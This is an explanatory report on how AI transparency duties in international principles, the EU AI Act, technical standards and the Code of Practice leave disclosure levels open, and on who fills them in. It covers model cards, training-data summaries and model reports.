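# Who decides how much transparency AI developers owe, and what happens when oversight bodies disagree

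## What AI principles and laws leave undecided about transparency

In AI governance, transparency means that developers tell others what their AI system can do, how they tested it, what data went into it and where it fails. International AI principles and a growing number of laws include transparency duties for developers, but they seldom specify how much developers must disclose. Instead, they use phrases such as "meaningful" information, "adequate" transparency, or information "appropriate to the context". These phrases are qualifiers, which limit a duty without fixing its extent. Somebody then has to set the disclosure bar, meaning the least a developer must disclose to meet the duty. That could be a standards committee, a regulator, a court or the developer itself, among others.

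### Model cards and system cards

Much of what developers disclose about their models appears in two kinds of document, and company researchers played a large part in inventing both.

A model card describes a model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group based mostly at Google, introduced the format in response to cases such as commercial face recognition, where researchers found high error rates for darker-skinned women only after the products were in use. The paper proposed a record of one to two pages in nine sections, from basic facts about the model to ethical considerations and caveats. The most important part was test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. As a precedent, the paper cited a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration order that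 drug companies break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

Unlike the Food and Drug Administration, which could give orders, Mitchell and colleagues could only make recommendations. Under their proposal, developers may tailor the sections to the model and its context, and need not reveal proprietary training techniques. Developers who cannot describe the training data in full should give "minimal allowable information", but the proposal does not say who decides what is allowable.

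A system card is a longer document on a released AI system, usually covering safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. The name comes from Meta, where *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. The company's first example, announced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), explained to ordinary users how Instagram ranks the posts in their feed. Meta went beyond model cards because the same image classifier can behave differently in a product that flags harmful posts and in one that recommends posts. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly argues that risk arises where data, model and product interact.

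The label "system card" has since come to mean a different kind of document. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, cites both formats as inspiration, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* now defines system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The card it analyses, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June, is 319 pages long according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic published corrections two days later. A September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers one model that the company released in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, a difference that a card on the model alone would not show.

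### Five texts and their qualifiers

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* is not legally binding. Under Principle 1.3, "AI actors", which include developers, should provide "meaningful information" that is "appropriate to the context" and in line with what is currently technically possible. This information should give people a general understanding of AI systems, make them aware when they are dealing with one, explain the factors behind an output ("where feasible and useful"), and enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. Ministers revised the text in May 2024, with one stated aim being to clarify what information AI actors should provide, but the revised principle still has all these qualifiers.

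UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the UN agency's member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily, calls for a level of transparency "appropriate to the context and impact". The reason given is that transparency may have to be partly limited to protect privacy, safety or security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), adopted a treaty on AI. Article 8, as LexBlog quotes it, obliges each party to take measures to ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) calls transparency "a question of degree, the state of the art, circumstances and context" where the technology is hard to explain. The treaty addresses states, and so far it has little legal effect on them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention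 on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, a single ratification (by the EU, on 15 May 2026) and no date of entry into force. The EU declared on ratifying that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its own AI Act. For a company selling in the EU, "adequate" therefore largely means what the AI Act requires, and some of the AI Act's terms are also open to interpretation.

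Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, made the fourth set of promises by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces. In Commitment VII, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they manage severe risks, except where disclosure would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the same commitment, they should still share fuller information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

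Article 13 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the five that places a legal duty directly on companies. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires the operation of these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Providers, who develop the systems and put them on the market, must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the intended purpose, level of accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and hardware needs.

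The principles and laws leave up to five questions open: who receives the information, what it covers, how detailed it must be, when it is due, and what the developer may withhold.

| Text | Who receives it | What it covers | How detailed | When | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Principle 1.3 | Stakeholders and people affected | Capabilities, limits, factors behind outputs | "meaningful", "appropriate to the context" | Open | Open |
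| UNESCO | "the respective addressees" | How a system came about; in serious cases perhaps code or datasets | "appropriate to the context and impact" | Open, though users should hear of AI use in a "timely manner" | What privacy, safety or security outweighs |
| Council of Europe, Article 8 | Each state decides | Each state decides | "adequate" | Open | Trade secrets, national security and other interests, after "a proper balance" |
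| Seoul commitment VII | The public, and "trusted actors" for the rest | How the company carries out its risk commitments | Open | Safety framework by the next summit, in France; test results open | What would raise risk or cost too much commercially |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | A minimum list | "sufficiently transparent", "appropriate type and degree" | With the system | No exception in the article |

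National rules have filled the gaps in different ways. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compared AI rules across jurisdictions and found that some governments require watermarks on AI output, some require developers to disclose information unprompted, and some give users a right to ask for it. Governments that chose the same type of requirement still differed on the details.

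### One test result under each text

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives a novice real help with several steps of making a dangerous pathogen. The developer could tell the public, a business customer, a regulator or nobody. It could also disclose different amounts of detail: a sentence admitting concern, a score with an explanation of the method, or the full transcripts, which an attacker might be able to use as instructions.

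Under OECD Principle 1.3, either one sentence in a model card or the score would plausibly count as meaningful information about capabilities. The principle does not mention a regulator, and a developer that published its model card six months after release could still claim to have followed it.

Under the UNESCO text, transparency may require sharing code or datasets when a system seriously threatens human rights, which suggests that more danger calls for more disclosure. But the text also includes safety and security among the reasons for disclosing less. It does not settle which consideration should take priority in the pathogen case, or who would receive the code.

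Developers owe nothing under the Council of Europe's treaty until a state passes or applies its own law. One state might require publication while another requires a confidential report to a health agency, and both could defend their requirements as "adequate".

The Seoul commitments come closest to the case because they are about severe risks. A signatory could publish the score and give the transcripts to its home government. It could also publish nothing, on the grounds that even the score would help attackers, and tell the government as much as it thought appropriate. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* read the exception that broadly, as freeing companies from providing any information where it applies. The words "except insofar as" favour a narrower reading, in which the company withholds only the harmful part. A more important ambiguity here is whether the phrase about disproportion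 applies to both halves of the exception or only to the half about commercial information. If it applies only to the commercial half, any increase in risk is enough to justify withholding information from the public.

Article 13 is the most exact of the five texts but has the least to offer on this finding. It does not cover the model by itself, because the AI Act puts general-purpose models under separate duties. It would apply if a company built the model into, for example, a program for sorting job applications. The provider would then have to warn deployers of known or foreseeable circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse", that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Few people would consider pathogen design a foreseeable misuse of recruitment software, so the employer would probably not be told about the finding. Article 13 also gives the public no right to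 the result.

### Proportionality

When transparency conflicts with secrecy or security, the usual test is proportionality, which requires that a burden suit its aim, go no further than the aim needs, and not outweigh the benefit. Elements of this test appear in the UNESCO text, which says that limits on human rights must be "reasonable, necessary and proportionate" and that no process in an AI system's life cycle may exceed what a legitimate aim requires. Lawyers usually apply the test in three steps, which can be illustrated with a proposed duty to publish the pathogen result.

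The first step is suitability, or whether the disclosure serves its aim. If the aim is to let outside scientists check the developer's safety claims, a score with a description of the method is suitable, but a bare statement that the model passed is not. The second step is necessity, or whether something less burdensome would serve the aim equally well. Giving the transcripts in confidence to a government laboratory might allow a proper check without helping attackers, which counts against full publication. But if the aim is to let the public compare developers, a confidential report does not serve it equally well, so it is not a valid alternative. Even a suitable and necessary disclosure fails the last step if its harm to the developer or to public safety outweighs the gain.

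The test's result depends heavily on two choices that come before it. Someone has to name the aim, and in the example, changing the aim changes the answer at the second step. Someone also has to decide whether the duty to disclose or the decision to withhold needs justifying. The Seoul formula makes public transparency the default, so withholding needs justifying. It then leaves the weighing to the company, which must compare a commercial loss it can estimate with a "societal benefit" that nobody can price. Outsiders can hardly check the comparison without seeing the information in question.

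### Rules, standards and the case for open words

Legal theory distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, from a standard, whose content someone works out afterwards in each case. "Publish the score of every pathogen test within 30 days of release" would be a rule, while "provide meaningful information" is a standard. Standards in this sense differ from technical standards, which are documents that engineering committees write and which often consist of rules.

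The same treaty can lead to either rules or standards. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists rule-based, principle-based and goal-based legislation among the ways a state may carry out the convention. Article 13 of the EU AI Act combines rules and standards. Its minimum list looks like a rule, but four of the seven items on a system's characteristics and performance are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", so the provider must judge whether to include them.

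One good reason to write standards here is that audiences differ. Mitchell and colleagues wanted their model cards to serve engineers, policymakers and people harmed by a model. Someone refused a loan needs different facts from an engineer choosing between models. Meta likewise wrote that data sheets, model cards and system cards are meant for different audiences.

Fixed lists of required disclosures also become outdated as technology changes. The OECD had to revise its definition of an AI system in 2023, four years after adopting it, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The Council of Europe's principles were "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them in rapidly changing contexts. If a legislature had made the 2018 model card a fixed legal requirement, chatbot developers would now have to report error rates by skin type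 but would not have to disclose anything about pathogens.

Some details do help attackers. Meta warned in 2022 that too much information in a system card could let malicious actors reverse-engineer a system, and it promised to look for the right balance. Wording this open-ended is a problem because the company choosing the balance also had secrets to keep. Developers are the first to interpret transparency standards because they must act on them. They also bear the burden of disclosure and know what the unpublished results contain.

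Commercial interest can also favour disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues expected some developers to volunteer details because buyers could then make informed choices between models. That incentive is weaker for unflattering results, such as a finding that a model helps novices make pathogens.

A developer's self-interested interpretation would matter less if someone independent reliably reviewed it. But the OECD, UNESCO and Seoul texts give nobody the power to overrule a developer's view of what is appropriate, and the Council of Europe's treaty is not yet in force. Under these four, the developer's interpretation will usually be final unless another law overrides it.

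Public authorities are responsible for enforcing Article 13, but providers do not have to comply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Open wording contributed to the delay. Among its reasons for acting, the European Commission cited a lack of guidance and of harmonised standards, the European technical standards meant to explain the high-risk requirements to providers in detail.

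## How standards bodies turn "appropriate" into lists and levels

The standards the EU is waiting for come from private associations, as do most technical standards on AI. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee called JTC 21. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards. Following any of these standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

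### From proposal to published text

An ISO standard starts as a proposal, often from a national standards body such as Germany's DIN. If enough countries vote to take it up and name experts to work on it, a working group drafts the text. Each country's national body then comments on the draft and casts one vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies have no vote, but they employ many of the experts and pay for their time.

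ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard on AI transparency, took this route. According to DIN's *ISO/IEC 12792* (2025), SC 42's working group on trustworthiness was responsible for it. Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2024), circulated the draft for comment in July 2024, and ISO published the standard in November 2025.

JTC 21 works similarly, except that larger countries' votes weigh more when CEN and CENELEC approve a standard. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the enquiry, the main consultation on the committee's first standard under the AI Act. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and send comments. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, could comment but not vote.

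Experts can join an IEEE working group without representing a country. To vote on the result, they must pay either an annual membership fee or a fee for that ballot, according to StandICT.eu's *IEEE*.

Readers often have to pay for standards as well. ISO (2025) charges 181 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 12792, and DIN's price starts at 207.20 euros. But the IEEE's transparency standard, IEEE 7001, is free to read, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

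### A taxonomy, a scale and a management process

ISO/IEC 12792 makes "appropriate" more specific by sorting what a developer could disclose into a taxonomy of "information elements" and relating them to the objectives of different stakeholders. arc42's *ISO/IEC 12792* recommends the standard to teams deciding which information about a model, its data, its governance or its context of use should go to which group. A company buying AI software could pick the elements it needs from the taxonomy and require them in the contract.

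The standard's taxonomy helps answer two questions that AI principles leave open, who receives information and what it covers. But it does not set how much a developer must disclose. A developer can use the standard to identify 30 relevant elements, then publish only five of them, with one sentence on each.

IEEE 7001 comes closer to setting an amount of transparency. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each category of stakeholder, "from minimally acceptable to stringent". The working group distinguished five categories: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The standard covers software as well as robots and vehicles, so a developer can apply it to a hiring tool.

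The table uses the level definitions in the working group's 2021 draft to rate a hypothetical tool that ranks applicants for an accounting job. It rates the tool for recruiters, who are its users. The tool comes with a guide showing sample applications and how the tool should rank them, and a practice mode that uses invented applicants. A button next to each ranking displays a short explanation.

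| Level | What users get | Does the hiring tool provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information that includes examples of expected behaviour | Yes, in the guide |
| 2 | Interactive training in simulated situations | Yes, in the practice mode |
| 3 | On request, an immediate explanation of what the system just did | Yes, through the button |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | No |
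| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | No |

The tool reaches level 3. To reach level 4, it would have to answer questions such as how it would rank the same applicant with two more years of experience. An outsider can check the rating by pressing the button, but there is no such test for whether information is "meaningful".

The developer still makes several decisions, including which level to target. IEEE 7001 provides a way to measure a finished system or specify a new one, but it does not set a required level for hiring tools. The developer could have aimed for level 1, written only the guide and met its target.

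The developer also decides what the explanation contains. "Limited relevant experience" and a list of the five factors that counted most are both brief and immediate, but a recruiter would learn much more from the list. Either could be misleading, for instance if a language model wrote a plausible reason that played no part in the ranking.

The rating also depends on the stakeholder group. A rejected applicant is not a user of this tool and would belong with the general public, for whom the developer would need a separate rating. Advertising "level 3 transparency" without naming the group would hide that applicants might learn nothing. The IEEE intends the standard for designers and operators, so the company that built the tool may also be the one rating it.

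ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI but lets the organisation decide how transparent its products are. A company that adopts the standard sets an AI policy, assesses risks and impacts, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and reviews how well these measures work. One control requires the company to determine what information users need and provide it. The company may leave out a control if it documents why.

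Outside auditors can certify that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001. They check whether it made and carried out its decisions in the required way, so a certificate doesn't show recruiters how much the company disclosed. Two developers of similar hiring tools could both be certified even if one gives recruiters 40 pages of test results and the other gives them a single page. The process still helps transparency somewhat, since a company that must record why it withheld a test result leaves evidence for a later investigation.

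### NIST's template for public documentation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on something closer to a standard model card. Its "zero drafts" are proposals it writes with public input and then gives to standards bodies. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the zero draft on documentation, came out in July 2026.

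The draft's template for models has eight fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the first is required, and it must contain enough information to identify the model. Governance is recommended, and the other six are optional. A document with a model's name and version number could therefore conform to the basic template without any test results.

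The developer from the previous section, whose model helped novices make a pathogen, could leave out the evaluation field. If it included the result in the document, it would have to use that field, which would make the result easier to find. The draft also recommends that documents be factual and precise and leave out proprietary information. Under the draft's conventions, a document can conform without following recommendations, so even accuracy is not strictly required.

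When informing readers conflicts with protecting information, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations decide "based on their context and organizational objectives". This is close to the OECD's "appropriate to the context", but it adds the organisation's own aims.

Stricter requirements could come from what the draft calls profiles, which anyone may write to adapt the template to a particular sector, risk level or region. A profile can make an optional field required, but it cannot loosen the template. A hospital group, for example, could write a profile that requires evaluation results and buy only from developers who follow it. The draft includes a default profile with more detailed requirements, but organisations can use a modified or different one if it does not suit them.

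The draft covers datasets and models but leaves out whole systems, including the classifiers that screen a model's output. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which are one model with different safeguards, could therefore share one document under the template. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had objected to this gap when NIST published an outline in 2025, and urged NIST to add clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz reply that documentation practices for systems are less mature and that they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others, and they invite suggestions.

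Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST planned to revise the text again, possibly for the last time, before submitting it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. Both committees would have to accept the proposal before international drafting could begin. ISO/IEC 12792 took 16 months to go from enquiry draft to publication, and NIST's text is still several steps short of an enquiry. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST expected to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national body.

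### How a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance

All the documents described so far are voluntary, and following them does not prove compliance with the AI Act. A harmonised standard is also voluntary, but it has a legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard, then assesses the published text and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, according to the Commission's request for AI standards, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives no such presumption.

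Suppose a harmonised standard listed ten facts that the provider of a hiring tool must give employers. A provider that supplied all ten could rely on the standard as evidence that its tool was "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13. An authority could still challenge the provider, but it would have to show why ten facts were not enough. A provider that preferred its own method would have to justify it without relying on the standard. Most providers would probably supply only the ten facts, so the committee's list would become the disclosure requirement in practice.

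No such list is available yet. JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). JTC 21 wrote a new standard partly because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit. According to a comparison by the British standards body BSI (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 offers nothing on the regulatory compliance strategy that Article 17 requires.

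The relevant standard for Article 13 is prEN 18229-2, on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, still listed it as under development in July. Its companion on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was further along and went out for enquiry in May.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, sets fixed dates, so the duties on hiring tools will start on 2 December 2027 even if the transparency standard is not ready. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the transparency draft would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the hiring rules apply.

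### Industry influence, paid access and open wording

Critics say companies have too much influence over the committees. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, received one about the transparency of the process and the diversity of experts in JTC 21. The voting rules support part of this criticism, because trade unions and consumer groups can comment as liaisons but need a national body to vote their way. Drafting also takes years of meetings, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity.

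Companies within the industry have different interests, however. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, focusing on how start-ups and smaller firms were dealing with the coming standards. A long list of required disclosures may suit a large provider with a compliance department better than it suits a small competitor.

Standards bodies and their supporters reply that the process is open and needs industry's knowledge. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, defends industry-led standards as flexible enough for fast-changing technology. Qualified experts are also in short supply. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European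 Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a lack of technical expertise. Removing company experts would worsen that shortage, so adding funded experts from other groups seems the better remedy.

A change of procedure in October 2025 weakened the argument that standards-setting is open. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft that does well at the enquiry stage to skip the final vote, with comments from the enquiry held over for the next version. A consumer group could point out a serious gap in the transparency draft and see it published unchanged. If the Commission cited that version, providers would benefit from the presumption of conformity until a revision was issued. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry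 remains open to all national members and stakeholders. EN 18286 seems to have gone to a final vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one closing on 11 June 2026.

Paid access is a smaller problem for developers than for everyone else. A company selling hiring software can easily afford a few hundred euros, while a rejected applicant who wants to know what the provider should have told the employer may have to buy several standards. Standards bodies say that sales help fund their work, but this is a weak argument for charging for access to text that has legal effects. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. Standards bodies can also open texts voluntarily, as the IEEE did when it made IEEE 7001 free.

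The complaint that standards merely repeat "as appropriate" is true of some. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the company to determine what users need, and NIST's draft repeatedly refers to the organisation's objectives. IEEE 7001 is more concrete because it specifies features, such as an explanation function, that a tool either has or lacks. Amironesei and Dunietz argue that their template is open because it has to work in all contexts, and that profiles for particular contexts can be stricter. This is reasonable if regulators or large customers write demanding profiles. If they leave that job to developers, the template will mostly standardise the layout of whatever developers choose to publish.

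### What happens when a standard is inadequate

The Commission's simplest remedy is to refuse to cite a standard, or to cite only part of it. Companies may still use an uncited standard, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity.

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard it finds inadequate. Suppose the transparency standard let providers of hiring tools omit error rates for older applicants whenever they considered the figures inappropriate to include. A member state could send the Commission a detailed explanation of why this falls short of the AI Act. The Commission would consult a committee of national representatives and then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. It could, for instance, exclude the clause on error rates and leave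 the rest in force. Providers that had relied on the clause would lose the presumption of conformity on that point but would not automatically be breaking the law.

Companies, charities and rejected applicants cannot lodge a formal objection themselves. They have to persuade a government or the European Parliament to do it.

The Commission can also write the missing requirements itself, as what the AI Act calls common specifications. Article 41 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) allows this only if the Commission has already requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, failed to comply with the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time. The Commission adopts the specifications under a procedure in which member states vote.

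Common specifications create the same presumption as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them, or the parts that overlap, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

A missed deadline is one of the grounds for using this power, and the AI standards were late. But in July 2026 lawmakers gave providers more time, noting that standards, common specifications and other aids were not yet available.

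## How the European Commission fills in the AI Act's open words

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, while its rules on high-risk systems were postponed. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Without waiting for a harmonised standard, the Commission wrote a form for one of the duties and had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that providers may sign to show that they meet the others.

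### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must tell companies that build on a model enough to understand what it can and cannot do. The Act's annexes list the minimum information for both duties. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and the Act leaves the details to a template from the AI Office. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

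Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, those so capable that their failure or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes this risk once training takes more than ten trillion trillion (10^25) calculations. The provider calculates the total and notifies the Commission. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the extra duties: test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Article 55 does not require the provider to publish any of this.

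### How the template defines "sufficiently detailed"

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets some disclosure requirements in numbers and is most exact about websites. A provider that scraped the web must name its crawlers, describe the kinds of site they visited, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

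Suppose a developer scraped training text from one million domains. It would rank them by how much content it took from each and name the top 100,000. A small company would name only 1,000, because it lists the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The 1,000 limit takes effect once a small company has scraped more than 20,000 domains.

Ranking by volume favours large sites. A photographer's personal website would probably be among the 900,000 domains that even the large developer leaves out. She could ask the developer whether it used her site. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions in good faith, but they don't have to.

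If the developer had instead downloaded the same pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, it would not have to name any domains. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, for which the developer gives a name and a link. Developers only have to do this for "large" datasets, which make up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text or images, used in training. A developer that trained on 40 public text datasets of equal size could describe them in general terms without naming any, because each would be 2.5% of the total. A developer may not split up a large dataset to get under the threshold.

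Other parts of the template require much less detail. Providers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two developers could tick the same box even if one used almost 10,000 times as much text as the other. For data licensed from rightsholders, providers say only whether they have any and what type it is. They name private datasets from other sources only if the public already knows about them.

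The Commission defended these choices as proportionate. It wrote that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and otherwise protected trade secrets. On this view, licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders signed the contracts and know what they sold. That is a reasonable answer for copyright holders. But the Commission says the summary should also help researchers, and the answer is weaker for them because they may want to know how much of a model's training data came from news publishers.

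The Commission received over 430 submissions before drafting the template, and later took comments from 111 stakeholders. Open Future (2024), a think tank, asked in a civil society blueprint for a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data. The AI Office's January 2025 draft (hosted by Open Future, 2025) would have required the top 10% for each type, as well as the total size of licensed data. The final template kept the 10% but merged the lists and dropped the requirement to report the size of licensed data. An illustrator who finds a site on the merged list cannot tell whether the developer took its pictures or just its text.

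### What providers wrote in the template

The largest developers published no summaries for months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for them in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI and Google had put very brief descriptions of training data in their model cards, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

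Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents they found on 242 points, weighted by importance. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got 93% for transparency. A Microsoft document on its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but did not claim to be a public summary, got 33%. Its answer to a question about which data Microsoft had used was that the company follows the relevant laws on personal information.

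Many more summaries appeared around the time the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have had a summary but did not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 each received a C and a D+.

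A provider can get a mediocre grade without breaking the law, because the scoring method treats optional fields as mandatory. But any provider that scraped the web must list domains, and in August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so website owners could not check whether the archive contained their pages. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Reddit is so large that it would almost certainly be in the top 10% of any crawl that included it, but the researchers found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

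Because the template calls for a list, outsiders can see that the list is missing. A phrase like "sufficiently detailed" could not have made that possible by itself. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that even full summaries of this kind would leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. A developer could name 100,000 domains without explaining why it chose them or what it filtered out.

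### The Code of Practice and its documentation form

The Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which combines the Act's lists of information for authorities and for downstream companies and marks who may see each item.

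| Item in the form | Companies building on the model | AI Office and national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, licence, types of input and output, outline of the architecture | Yes | On request |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it | Yes, in general terms | On request |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it checked for bias | No | On request |
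| Main design choices in training, and the reasons for them | No | On request |
| Computing power and energy used | No | On request |

The maker of the hiring tool would therefore learn roughly where the model's training data came from but not how the provider checked it for bias, which may matter more for ranking job applicants. The maker can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model or meet its own duties, and signatories promise to reply within 14 days except in unusual circumstances.

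Authorities receive the completed form only if the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national authority. The Office must give the legal basis for its request and ask only for what is necessary. The public has no right to the form, and signatories only have to consider whether they can publish some of it.

### Model reports and what the public gets

Under the safety chapter, signatories write a model report before they release a model with systemic risk. In it, they describe the model and its safeguards, give the results of the risk assessment, include any reports from outside evaluators, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They send the report to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version by the release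 date.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

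Under the Code, somebody has to show that publication is necessary, whereas the Seoul commitments require a justification for withholding information. Several companies have agreed to both, but the stricter Seoul default is not legally binding.

The developer whose model helped novices make a pathogen would have to report the finding to the AI Office, along with the test method and enough examples for officials to interpret the score. The developer would then decide whether outsiders need a summary. It could argue that the AI Office already has the evidence and that publication would add nothing to safety. Outside biologists might reply that they could spot a flaw in the test, but only if they knew about the test.

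The provider makes the first judgement, and the Commission can challenge it. Officials have the full report, so they can compare it with what the provider published. Forcing publication is harder, because the phrase "if and insofar as" comes from the Code, and Article 55 of the Act contains no general duty to publish. The Commission can order measures to reduce a risk after its own evaluation raises serious concerns, and it might try to include publication among them. It could also argue that a signatory that withholds a necessary summary is not following the Code and can no longer rely on it. The Commission cannot simply publish the report itself, because the Act obliges it to protect trade secrets. The provider could take the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

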